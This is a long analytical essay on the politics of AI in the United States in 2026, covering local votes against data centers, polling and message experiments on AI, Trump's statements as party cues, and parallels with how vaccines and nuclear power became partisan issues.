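Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who wanted a moratorium on new AI data centers, lost the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin by fewer than 4,000 votes. Polls had given her a double-digit lead, according to an opinion piece in Wisconsin Watch (2026). Heatmap News found that in North Carolina, a Democrat and a Republican backed by AI companies both beat rivals who were more critical of local projects. In Laramie County, Wyoming, ten Republicans competed for three nominations to the county board, and none of the winners was seen as an opponent of data centers, according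 to WyoFile (2026). The most outspoken opponent came fifth.

Results in Kentucky were more mixed. Data center opponents did better in some counties than in Mason County, where Max Moran started a Facebook group against a proposed data center and then ran for the county's top office. WVXU's *The fight over data centers was front and center* (2026) reported that he lost the Republican primary to a candidate who largely avoided taking a position on the project.

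These are a handful of races that reporters chose because data centers were already a local story. Incumbents usually win primaries anyway, and Hong came close. But the pattern is consistent with TrueDot's 3%. People can strongly dislike data centers and still choose politicians for other reasons.

### Local votes on data centers

Local ballot measures are a better test of whether opposition crosses party lines, because people vote directly on data centers and the ballot lists no party labels. The first was in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city with a data center project that Trump had backed. Voters there approved limits on future projects by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*).

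Data centers lost 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states on 3 November, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Teale's *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (2026) also found one success in more than 40 votes. Lundry, who built an online tracker for these measures, counted 46 defeats out of 47. Nine of the measures on Lundry's list did not use the words "data center".

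The exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, was one of those. About 75% of its 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. They may have been voting against red tape more than for data centers.

Most of the defeats were by wide margins. The more restrictive side won about 77% of the vote in the median measure and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes across all 47. Lundry found that opposition was strongest when the ballot question was directly about data centers.

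| Type of measure | Number of measures | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General rules for approving development | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure required data centers in Perry, Ohio, to post a bond if they took tax incentives, and 87% of voters supported it.

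Democrats are unlikely to have produced these results alone. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, takes them as evidence that people in both parties want to stop data centers. The results aren't broken down by party, but an example shows how much Republican support a landslide would need in a Republican town. Suppose Republicans cast 60% of the votes in a town where the restrictive side won 77%. Even if every other voter backed restrictions, they would supply only 40 of those 77 points, so about 62% of Republicans would have to support restrictions too. If 85% of the other voters backed restrictions, the Republican share would have to be about 72%.

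Polling shows the same pattern. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. Majorities of both parties were opposed, but the 25-point gap between them is at least as large as the gaps on AI's risks and pace in the 2026 polls. Whether the agreement or the gap matters more depends on how the decision is made. A referendum is decided by majority, so 62% opposition among Republicans is plenty. In Congress, a Republican whose voters are split 62 to 38 and whose president strongly supports data centers has much less reason to act.

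The places that held votes were not typical of the country. In many of them, residents had to collect signatures to get a vote, and they often did so because a company wanted to build nearby. A vote in a town with no proposed project might be closer. But local governments have also adopted restrictions in many places that held no referendum. Miklian counted 603 local restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. They covered 445 counties, or about one American county in seven. A county was more likely to adopt its first restriction after a neighboring county had, which would make sense if residents and officials were learning from each other.

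### What data center votes measure

People may vote against a data center for reasons other than opposition to AI. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, ahead of harm from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%).

OpenAI paid for that survey and presumably prefers the finding that people object to their bills rather than to its products, so the survey may understate the share worried mainly about AI. Even so, most of these measures would probably have passed if nobody had worried about AI. If 15% of the people who voted for restrictions had switched sides, the median restrictive vote would have fallen from 77% to about 65%. If the true share were twice as high and 30% had switched, it would have fallen to about 54%, still a majority.

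Opposition to data centers also grows as they get closer to home. When Stockton University polled people in New Jersey, 40% opposed data centers in the country as a whole, 52% opposed them in their state and 65% opposed them in their own town. Worry about losing control of AI can't explain this increase, because a dangerous AI system would be no safer if its computers were in the next state. Noise, land use and water are local problems, and they bring together people with little else in common. PBS reported that conservative farmers and ranchers had joined left-leaning environmental groups over drought, pollution and shrinking farmland.

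Lundry argues that data centers were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could vote against. That explains much, but perhaps not the results of an October poll of 2,500 registered voters in Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). When asked what single cash payment would persuade them to accept a data center near them, a majority said that no amount would be enough. Among those who would accept a payment, the median price was about $10,000, which would cover many electricity bills.

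The poll probably exaggerates how many people would turn down a real check, because respondents gave up no money by refusing a hypothetical one. In at least one real case, a developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, proposed paying residents $10,000 each, and some of them compared the offer to a bribe. They were objecting to the people making the offer, and a larger payment might only have strengthened that objection.

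Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, also seem to have wanted more than to stop a particular building. The city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings in November, with about 80% in favor of doing so.

### Is distrust what the allies share?

The critics use similar language. Bannon complained about "oligarchs", and *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (McCoy, 2026), an essay for a left-wing website, calls opposition to AI part of a struggle against "tech oligarchical power". After the vote, Conserve Ohio, which wants to ban large data centers in the state's constitution, told elected officials to stop "the self-dealing, corporate fealty, and greed", as The Highland County Press reported in *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around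 Ohio*. A Texas organiser said in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) that rural people had noticed officials giving billions to data centers while closing schools for lack of money.

Campaigners choose such language because they think it will work, so it is weak evidence of what voters feel. There is stronger evidence from Piqua, Ohio, where voters banned data centers by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving one for Meta. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of people said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who said the data centers themselves had.

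Some of this distrust is a reaction to how companies and officials arranged the projects. Miklian describes developers choosing sites, negotiating tax breaks and agreeing on infrastructure in private, sometimes before residents have heard of a project. The official Moran hoped to replace in Kentucky acknowledged signing a nondisclosure agreement with the developer. People who had trusted their council until then could reasonably stop trusting it. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centers, found complaints about contested approvals and declining trust between residents, local governments and developers. The study can't show whether the people posting were already suspicious, and Reddit users aren't representative of voters.

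If secrecy creates the distrust, opposition to data centers is partly a cause of anti-establishment feeling rather than a result of it. Negotiating openly might then reduce both the opposition and the distrust. If opponents already distrusted the establishment, openness would help much less.

Navigator Research tested the populist message more directly in a poll of battleground areas. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reports that 65% of voters agreed that AI executives were "part of a corrupt elite" who profit from harmful, addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics. But the statement combines several accusations, and someone who agrees with only one of them may still agree with the whole statement.

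Distrust of AI companies alone would also be unlikely to produce landslides. In the Marquette Law School Poll in June, 57% of adults had little or no confidence in these companies. If all of them voted for restrictions and the towns were like the rest of the country, a 77% vote would still require support from nearly half of everyone else (20 of the remaining 43 points). Distrustful people may have been keener on restrictions, but many people who did not particularly distrust AI companies must have voted the same way. That is closer to a broad consensus than to a division by trust. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking voters in these towns both how they voted and how much they trusted the companies and the council.

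Sanders and Bannon are closer to ordinary voters on data centers than Congress is. Most Republican voters oppose a data center in their own community, but no Republican in Congress had backed the national moratorium by September. Democratic leaders were cautious too. In July, neither Chuck Schumer nor Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leaders in the Senate and the House, had supported a specific proposal (Mathis, 2026, *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*). There is far less evidence on superintelligence. Sanders, Bannon and the signatories of the 2025 statement all want to stop companies from building it, but none of the local measures put to voters was about that.

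## Can politicians turn AI into a party issue?

An *elite cue* is a signal from a politician or other leader that shows followers what people like them think. Most people don't have time to study every new policy question, so they look to leaders they consider relevant. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) gives climate change as an example. Cues from American leaders influenced news coverage and the views of each party's supporters, which partly explains why Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether climate change is real.

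Politicians can change how much people worry about AI without teaching them anything about it. A Republican who is vaguely uneasy about AI hears Trump dismiss the danger, assumes that is her party's position, and worries a little less. A Democrat may hear the same remark and worry more, because people also infer their own side's position from what a leader they dislike says.

Cues from politicians should influence voters most when the parties take clear and opposing positions, because otherwise voters can't tell which position is their side's. Voters also have to hear those positions repeatedly, since most pay little attention to politics. And they need to have little experience of the issue themselves, because a politician can change someone's mind about a remote danger more easily than about her electricity bill.

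An invented example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose 60% of Republicans worry about AI, half of them hear Trump dismiss the danger, and one in five of those who hear him stop worrying. Worry among Republicans falls by 6 points (60 × 0.5 × 0.2). If half of the people who hear him ignore him because a Republican they trust disagrees, it falls by only 3. But if the same remark raises worry among Democrats by 3 points, the party gap still moves by 6, because dissent among Republicans doesn't limit the reaction among Democrats.

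American leaders could have taken different sides on AI than they later did. When Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 local officials in October 2020, Republicans supported self-driving cars less than other officials did. Six years later, a Republican president was telling the country not to fear AI.

### Experiments with political messages

In late 2024, parties in the United States and Europe still said little about AI in their platforms and social media posts. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what might happen if politicians talked about it more. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, and randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or no statement.

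The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Respondents had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before continuing.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. They could also support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

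| Change compared with reading no statement (percentage points) | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any of the petitions | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The statements changed what people wanted but did not make them more willing to act. They also weakened support for the more extreme petitions. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, and the balanced statement reduced willingness to sign the optimistic one by 3.4 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces both mobilization and polarization, which would help explain why politicians had not taken up the issue.

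The results don't fully support that conclusion. The pessimistic statement did not significantly reduce anyone's willingness to sign, so a politician who warned voters about AI would have lost nothing by it. The study also mostly measured what people said they would do. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

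A more basic problem is that the experiment used a fictitious politician, who can't tell voters where their own party stands. It therefore tested arguments about AI rather than party cues, and the two seem to work differently. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, while the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Both statements drew people away from their earlier views, whereas a party cue would tend to push Democrats and Republicans apart.

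The effects didn't last, either. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents in December and January, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or for any particular policy. A lot had happened in between, including Trump's election and the fall of the German government. Still, the effect of a single statement seems to wear off within a couple of months, so a politician who wanted to change opinion on AI would have to keep repeating the message.

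Other researchers expect a partisan fight. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians that found voters already divided along party lines over who wins and loses from AI. Sophie Borwein and her co-authors sorted respondents into four groups by their beliefs about AI's effects on jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses, which might include banning some systems. Optimists preferred to help workers adapt through education and retraining. Because these beliefs already matched people's politics, the researchers think politicians could easily exploit them.

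The word "easily" seems too strong. Nobody in that survey read a political message, so it shows where opinion was divided but not whether a politician could divide it further. Battiston and colleagues also cite earlier work by Borwein's team, in which promises to protect workers helped candidates less when the threat was automation or AI than when it was jobs moving abroad. Borwein's team may still be right about the partisan fight, because its prediction concerns real leaders who belong to parties, and the experiment in late 2024 included none.

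### Messages meant for both sides

Campaigners for stricter AI rules have tried to find messages that work on voters of every party. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

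Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about AI threatening human existence did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This kind of test only ranks messages against each other, so even the worst of them might persuade people. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and one for the Centre for Future Generations, both of which want the public to take AI's risks more seriously. But the researchers began from a concern about extinction and advise campaigners to talk about something else, so they were not promoting their own favorite argument.

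The poor result for existential risk also has a drawback for those campaigners. People have less experience of extinction than of any other danger, so a party leader's opinion should influence them most on that risk.

In Britain, a message about billionaires won majorities at both ends of the political spectrum. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements. Overall, 63.5% chose the one that called for reining in the "unchecked power" of billionaires and wealthy corporations that use technologies like AI for their own benefit, while 27.1% chose the one that called for supporting the businesses, engineers and scientists behind those technologies. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the online version of the same study, breaks the answers down by voting intention.

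| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Support business | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (left) | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Labour (centre-left) | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Reform UK (populist right) | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Conservative (centre-right) | 47% | 49% | 4% |

The populist right was more receptive than the traditional right, as expected under the anti-establishment account. This frame won majorities of both Green and Reform voters, and Diffusion, the research group behind the study, calls it the only one it tested that bridges the divide between them. Support still differed by 35 points between the two groups.

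The question also had no version that left out the billionaires, so we can't tell how much mentioning them increased support. Elsewhere in the survey, 85% of people agreed that strong laws were needed to make AI safe, and 10% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly. The two questions offered different alternatives, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that attacking billionaires attracts more people than asking for strong laws.

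Naming a billionaire could undo the effect. Among Reform voters, 44% viewed Elon Musk favorably, compared with 3% of Green voters, so many people would be able to tell which side an attack on him came from.

Optimism about AI divided voters more than criticism did. Diffusion asked respondents to give each of five recorded messages a score out of 100. The message about innovation and growth was the only one that Conservative voters scored higher than Labour voters did (71.5 against 69.1), and Green voters gave it 59.3. Nearly everyone liked it while listening, and the groups diverged only when they rated it afterwards.

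Diffusion and CPS Insights ran the survey, and YouGov collected answers from 2,911 adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Stone, who directs Diffusion, writes that philanthropy paid for the work and that no funder influenced the questions or findings. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a summary page for the project, names the Minderoo Foundation as a partner. It also puts Labour voters' support for reining in billionaires at 73% instead of 62%. Diffusion advises campaigners to use the billionaire message to build support for regulation across parties, so it would help if someone else repeated the test.

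### What Trump told Republicans

None of these messages came from a leader whom voters already followed. Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 did, and they provide a messy real-world test.

He had already taken a side on data centers in August, when he wrote that communities opposing them "want to be backwards and poor", according to ABC News. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and he argued in social media posts that regulation would put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

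Five days later he made the party cue explicit. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, reports that Trump listed "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" among the hoaxes he blamed on the "Radical Left", alongside his two impeachments. Even Republicans who had not followed the debate about AI could tell from this which side was supposed to be worried. The same day, Trump asked followers to vote on a grander name for the technology, such as "Superior Intelligence".

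His later statements were harder to follow. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can accept light rules and reject heavy ones. But a voter who heard in September that the danger was invented, and in November that it needed careful management, heard two different cues.

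### Republican politicians did not all follow

By 18 September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is a lot of open disagreement with Trump in one week, but a small share of the more than 250 Republicans in Congress.

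Candidates mostly broke with him on issues that affect voters' daily lives more directly. Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and wanted limits on how chatbots interact with children. He had taken no position on the safety risks major AI companies might create. In Ohio, Jon Husted disagreed with him about who should pay for data centers' utilities. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said that data center companies had dug their own grave.

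Mike Rogers in Michigan went further than the others and called for slower AI development so that the government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, argued in response that Rogers would put whatever Trump wanted ahead of voters, and cited the president's statements on AI regulation. Rogers had not publicly replied when ABC News reported the attack.

Rogers's case shows why a party can find it hard to keep sending mixed signals on AI. A Republican who wants to slow AI down gives voters a reason to think the issue isn't partisan, but the Democrat in the race has a strong incentive to persuade them that it is.

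### Did Republican voters follow?

Many Republicans did not seem to know Trump's position. In the September poll *Trump and AI*, taken just after the first "hoax" remark, 58% of Republicans either thought he put safety ahead of innovation or were not sure. If cues work only when a politician's position is clear, most Republicans had not received a clear enough cue from Trump.

Trump's remarks didn't end the demand for rules either. Three weeks later, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted the government to write new regulations for AI, as Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) noted. Stan disputes Trump's account of a Democratic campaign by citing a New York Times/Siena poll in which 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centers to power AI. The poll shows that many Republicans were opposed, but not how they reacted to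 Trump, because it came out on 15 September, four days before he blamed the left.

Measuring a reaction requires asking the same question before and after. Navigator Research's tracking of AI's net favorability comes closest to this. Between September and early October, net favorability rose by 16 points among Republicans and 10 points nationally. If Republicans were 40% of each sample, it rose by about 6 points among everyone else, about 10 points less than among Republicans.

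A successful cue would produce this pattern, but so could chance. With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 18 points. Also, if some of the first poll's interviews took place after September 14, the "before" figure includes people who had already heard the remark.

In polls on AI's pace, however, the share of Democrats who thought AI was developing too quickly rose by 8 points between July and late September, while the share of Republicans fell by 2 points. This might seem to show that Trump had no effect on his own party.

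But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a cue from the effects of other events at the same time. The leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown that same month, which gave anyone a reason to worry more. If their warnings would otherwise have raised worry among Republicans by 8 points, as much as it rose among Democrats, then something lowered it by 10, and Trump is the obvious explanation. If the warnings had no effect and Democrats were simply reacting against Trump, he lowered worry among Republicans by only 2 points. The published figures fit both explanations equally well, and differences between the two pollsters add further uncertainty.

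A survey experiment could test whether politicians can turn AI into a party issue. Researchers would randomly assign Republicans to read Trump's "hoax" remark, a warning from a Republican senator, both or neither, and then ask everyone how worried they were about AI. Comparing people who read only Trump's remark with people who read neither would show the effect of his remark. Comparing people who read both with people who read only Trump's remark would show how much the senator's warning offset that effect. None of the political-message experiments described above used a real leader's words.

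### Are mixed signals enough to stop party sorting?

Republicans who disagree with Trump about AI probably won't stop opinion from dividing by party, though they may slow it down. The parties were already 21 points apart in strong concern by March 2026, six months before Trump called the danger a hoax, so the divide did not depend on his remark. Republican dissent also does nothing to stop Democrats from growing more worried in reaction to him.

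Trump's record on data centers shows the limits of his influence. He supported them clearly and often, but few Republicans, even among his strongest supporters, wanted one in their community. They could picture the building, the noise and the effect on their bills. A voter who wonders whether people might lose control of an advanced AI system has nothing as concrete to check a politician's opinion against.

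Republican candidates disagreed with Trump most openly on data centers, children and electricity costs, where voters were least likely to need their guidance. A different view from within the party would matter most on loss of control of AI, but voters heard about that from about a dozen lawmakers and very few of the party's candidates. Worry about local and family harms could therefore remain common in both parties while worry about losing control of AI becomes more concentrated among Democrats. Trump's inconsistency is some protection against this, because the effects of a single message fade quickly. It would offer little protection if he or the party's next leader settled on one answer and repeated it.

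## How did vaccines and nuclear power become party issues?

Distrust of officials and companies was part of the opposition to vaccines and nuclear power long before either became a party issue. The Covid-19 pandemic divided the parties over vaccines within about three years. The divide over nuclear power formed slowly after the 1970s and persists even though leaders of both parties now support the technology.

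### Vaccine doubts in both parties

Support for vaccines fell well before it divided Americans by party. In 2001, 94% of Americans told Gallup that it was extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children, and Democrats and Republicans barely differed, according to NY1 (2024). The figure had fallen to 84% by 2015, and Gallup found the same share in December 2019.

Many of the doubts in those years were about autism. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause it, in a paper that its journal later retracted. The idea attracted Americans in both parties. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an environmental lawyer who was then a Democrat, campaigned against vaccine ingredients, and Donald Trump linked vaccines to autism in a Republican debate in 2015. A year later, 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans told Pew that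 children should be required to have the MMR vaccine to attend public school (The 19th, 2025).

Republicans felt less strongly than other adults about the importance of vaccination even before the pandemic, though. In Gallup's 2019 survey, 52% of Republicans and 58% of all adults called it "extremely important". If Republicans were about 45% of the sample, the figure for everyone else was about 63%, a gap of roughly 11 points.

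Distrust predicted who rejected vaccines better than party did. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding surveyed 5,323 people in 24 countries for *The psychological roots of anti-vaccination attitudes* (2018). Opposition was strongest among people who believed in conspiracy theories and people who resented being told what to do. It was also somewhat more common among individualists who accepted social hierarchy, so it leaned slightly to the right.

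State laws didn't follow party lines either. Every state required vaccines for school, but most let parents claim a religious or philosophical exemption. For years, Mississippi and West Virginia, two conservative states, had the strictest laws and allowed only medical exemptions. California, a liberal state, adopted the same policy in 2015 after a measles outbreak at Disneyland.

### How Covid-19 divided the parties

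According to KFF (2026), a health research organisation, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, in early 2020. That agreement broke down over school closures, masks and limits on gatherings, before a vaccine was available.

Party leaders sent mixed signals about the Covid vaccine. Trump's administration paid for much of its development and wanted the credit. In October 2020 Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she wouldn't take a vaccine just because Trump told her to. Yet Republicans were not more willing than Democrats to get vaccinated, so voters can't simply have been copying their leaders. When Trump recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed.

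Republicans could still take cues for refusing the vaccine from politicians and conservative broadcasters who were more hostile to it than Trump was. But voters chose which cues to follow, and by then the person urging them to get vaccinated was usually Joe Biden or one of his officials.

In September 2021 Biden announced that companies with 100 or more employees would have to require either vaccination or weekly tests. Republican-led states sued, and some passed laws or issued orders against such requirements. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers but allowed a separate mandate for health workers. The divide predated the mandate, since Republicans had already been slower to get vaccinated that summer. But the mandate changed the argument from whether the vaccine was a good idea to whether a Democratic president could make people take it.

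By the autumn of 2021, roughly nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans had received at least one dose. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio*, estimated how this difference may have affected deaths. They matched about 538,000 deaths in the two states to voter records and compared each party's deaths with the number expected from earlier years. After May 2021, when all adults could get the vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Before then, the rates had differed little. The gap was concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates, as we would expect if vaccines explained it, but the researchers didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated.

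### From Covid-19 to measles

The divide then spread to vaccines that Americans had given their children for decades. Republican support for requiring the MMR vaccine in public schools fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025). Democrats' support stayed about the same. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who called childhood vaccination "extremely important" fell from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024. TechTarget reports that 63% of Democrats said the same in 2024, so the gap had grown to 37 points.

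People still broadly agree on some questions. The table combines Pew's October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults, KFF's January 2026 survey of 1,426 adults, and a March and April 2026 survey of 2,205 adults reported in *One Year In* (2026) by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines are very or somewhat safe | Harvard | 96% | 85% | 11 points |
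| The MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks | Pew Research Center | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| Confident that the hepatitis B vaccine is safe for children | KFF | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| Schools should require childhood vaccines | Harvard | 91% | 65% | 26 points |
| Childhood vaccines are very safe | Harvard | 76% | 46% | 30 points |
| Public schools should require the MMR vaccine | Pew Research Center | 86% | 52% | 34 points |
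| The government should cut the childhood vaccine schedule | Harvard | 18% | 65% | 47 points |
| Confident that Covid-19 vaccines are safe for children | KFF | 79% | 28% | 51 points |

Most Republicans still think childhood vaccines are safe. In a February Reuters/Ipsos poll, 81% of them said vaccines for diseases such as measles are safe, and answers had changed little since 2020, according to CMM's *Poll Finds Americans Trust Vaccines* (2026). Many more Republicans object to vaccine requirements than doubt the vaccines' safety. CIDRAP's *4 in 5 Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, poll finds* reports that opponents of school mandates mentioned parental choice more than safety when the Harvard team asked for their reasons in March 2025. In Pew's survey, 71% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats wanted parents of young children to have a major role in vaccine policy.

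That looks like a difference in values, which can explain why it was Republicans who turned against mandates, but not the timing. Republicans surely cared about parental choice in 2019 too, when 79% of them supported the school rule. Few of them had seen the rule as a threat to that choice, and the fight over Covid-19 rules probably led more of them to see it that way.

By 2025, 45% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats thought drug companies' interests influenced scientists' findings on childhood vaccines most of the time. The share of Republicans who thought concern for children usually influenced those findings had fallen by 18 points since 2016. It's hard to say whether distrust or opposition to mandates came first, since someone who resents a mandate has a reason to think badly of the scientists behind it.

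The timing also depends on the question. In Joseph Uscinski's surveys, opposition to vaccines moved right only between 2022 and 2024, but Pew's series shows Republicans turning against school vaccine requirements by 2023 at the latest. Perhaps opposition to mandates came first, and broader hostility to vaccines followed as politicians and activists who already held that view joined Trump's coalition. Kennedy, the best known of them, endorsed Trump in August 2024.

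### Vaccine sceptics in charge

Kennedy became health secretary in February 2025, and that June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC announced major changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. These and others that began the previous October cut the number of diseases for which the agency routinely recommended vaccination from 17 to 11.

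The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, and in March a federal court temporarily blocked the changes, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The administration appealed. By 9 June Trump had responded with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and told parents and doctors to space them out, Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports. Florida planned to end all its school vaccine requirements.

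Democrats lost much of their trust in the CDC over this period. The table shows the share of each party that had at least a fair amount of trust in the agency in KFF's polls. The Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* supplies some of the figures. KFF asked about trust in the CDC on the coronavirus in 2020, on vaccines from 2023 to January 2026, and on health in general in the last poll.

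| KFF poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | about 85% | 90% |
| September 2023 | 88% | about 40% |
| April 2025 | about 70% | 51% |
| September 2025 | 64% | about 40% |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% |
| Mid-2026 | 58% | 49% |

The Harvard poll found that trust in the CDC fell far more steeply among Democrats, from 92% in March 2025 to 34% a year later, while trust among Republicans rose from 63% to 67%. In KFF's polls Democrats still trust the CDC slightly more than Republicans do, but in Harvard's they trust it much less. The order of the questions may be one reason for the difference. Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the Annenberg Public Policy Center pointed out that Harvard asked this question after two others about the periods before and during Trump's administration (quoted in Grabenstein, 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*).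 Respondents already thinking about Trump were more likely to answer as partisans.

Some of the fall was probably a reaction to Trump's return. Democrats' trust had dropped by about 18 points by April 2025, when Kennedy had been in office for only two months. But about 85% of Democrats trusted the CDC in March 2020, also under Trump, so they didn't distrust it simply because a Republican was president. Their trust fell another 15 points by January 2026, while Kennedy replaced the advisers and the CDC changed the schedule. Among Democrats who had heard about the new schedule, 80% told KFF it made them trust the agencies less. The timing supports their explanation, though people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

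Republicans did not regain the trust they had lost. Their loyalty seems to be to Kennedy rather than to the CDC, which he oversees. KFF found that in mid-2026, 64% of Republicans trusted Kennedy for health information but only 49% trusted the CDC.

Democrats now distrust the CDC more, but they still support vaccines. In the Harvard polls, 90% of them supported school vaccine requirements in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Many people seem to have turned from the CDC to other authorities. In a March 2026 Annenberg poll, about three-quarters or more of Americans trusted the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics, while about six in ten trusted the CDC.

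This is strong evidence that distrust of government no longer drives the party divide over vaccines. If it did, Democrats should have become more doubtful about vaccines as their trust in the CDC fell. Instead, each party has kept its view of vaccines and changed its view of the agency. That makes trust hard to rebuild, because whatever wins back one party may drive away the other, as KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* warns. More independence from politicians might appeal to both, since majorities of each are not confident that the agencies are free of outside interference.

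### Nuclear power before the party divide

Both parties backed nuclear power in its early years. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican president, launched the Atoms for Peace program in 1953, and many Democrats in Congress thought he was moving too slowly. In 1956 the Senate passed a Democratic bill to have the government build reactors itself, though the House rejected it.

Opposition to nuclear power appeared in the 1960s, when environmentalists worried about power plants warming rivers, according to IEEE Spectrum. Radiation from weapons tests later led people to ask about reactor waste. In the 1970s the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader organized national conferences against nuclear power, and in 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at the site of a planned plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire. But more Americans supported nuclear power than opposed it. In a 1976 poll, 48% favored building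 more plants and 31% were against it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

One of the critics' best arguments was that the Atomic Energy Commission couldn't be trusted on safety, because it both regulated and promoted nuclear power and so had a reason to play down problems. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own scientists questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

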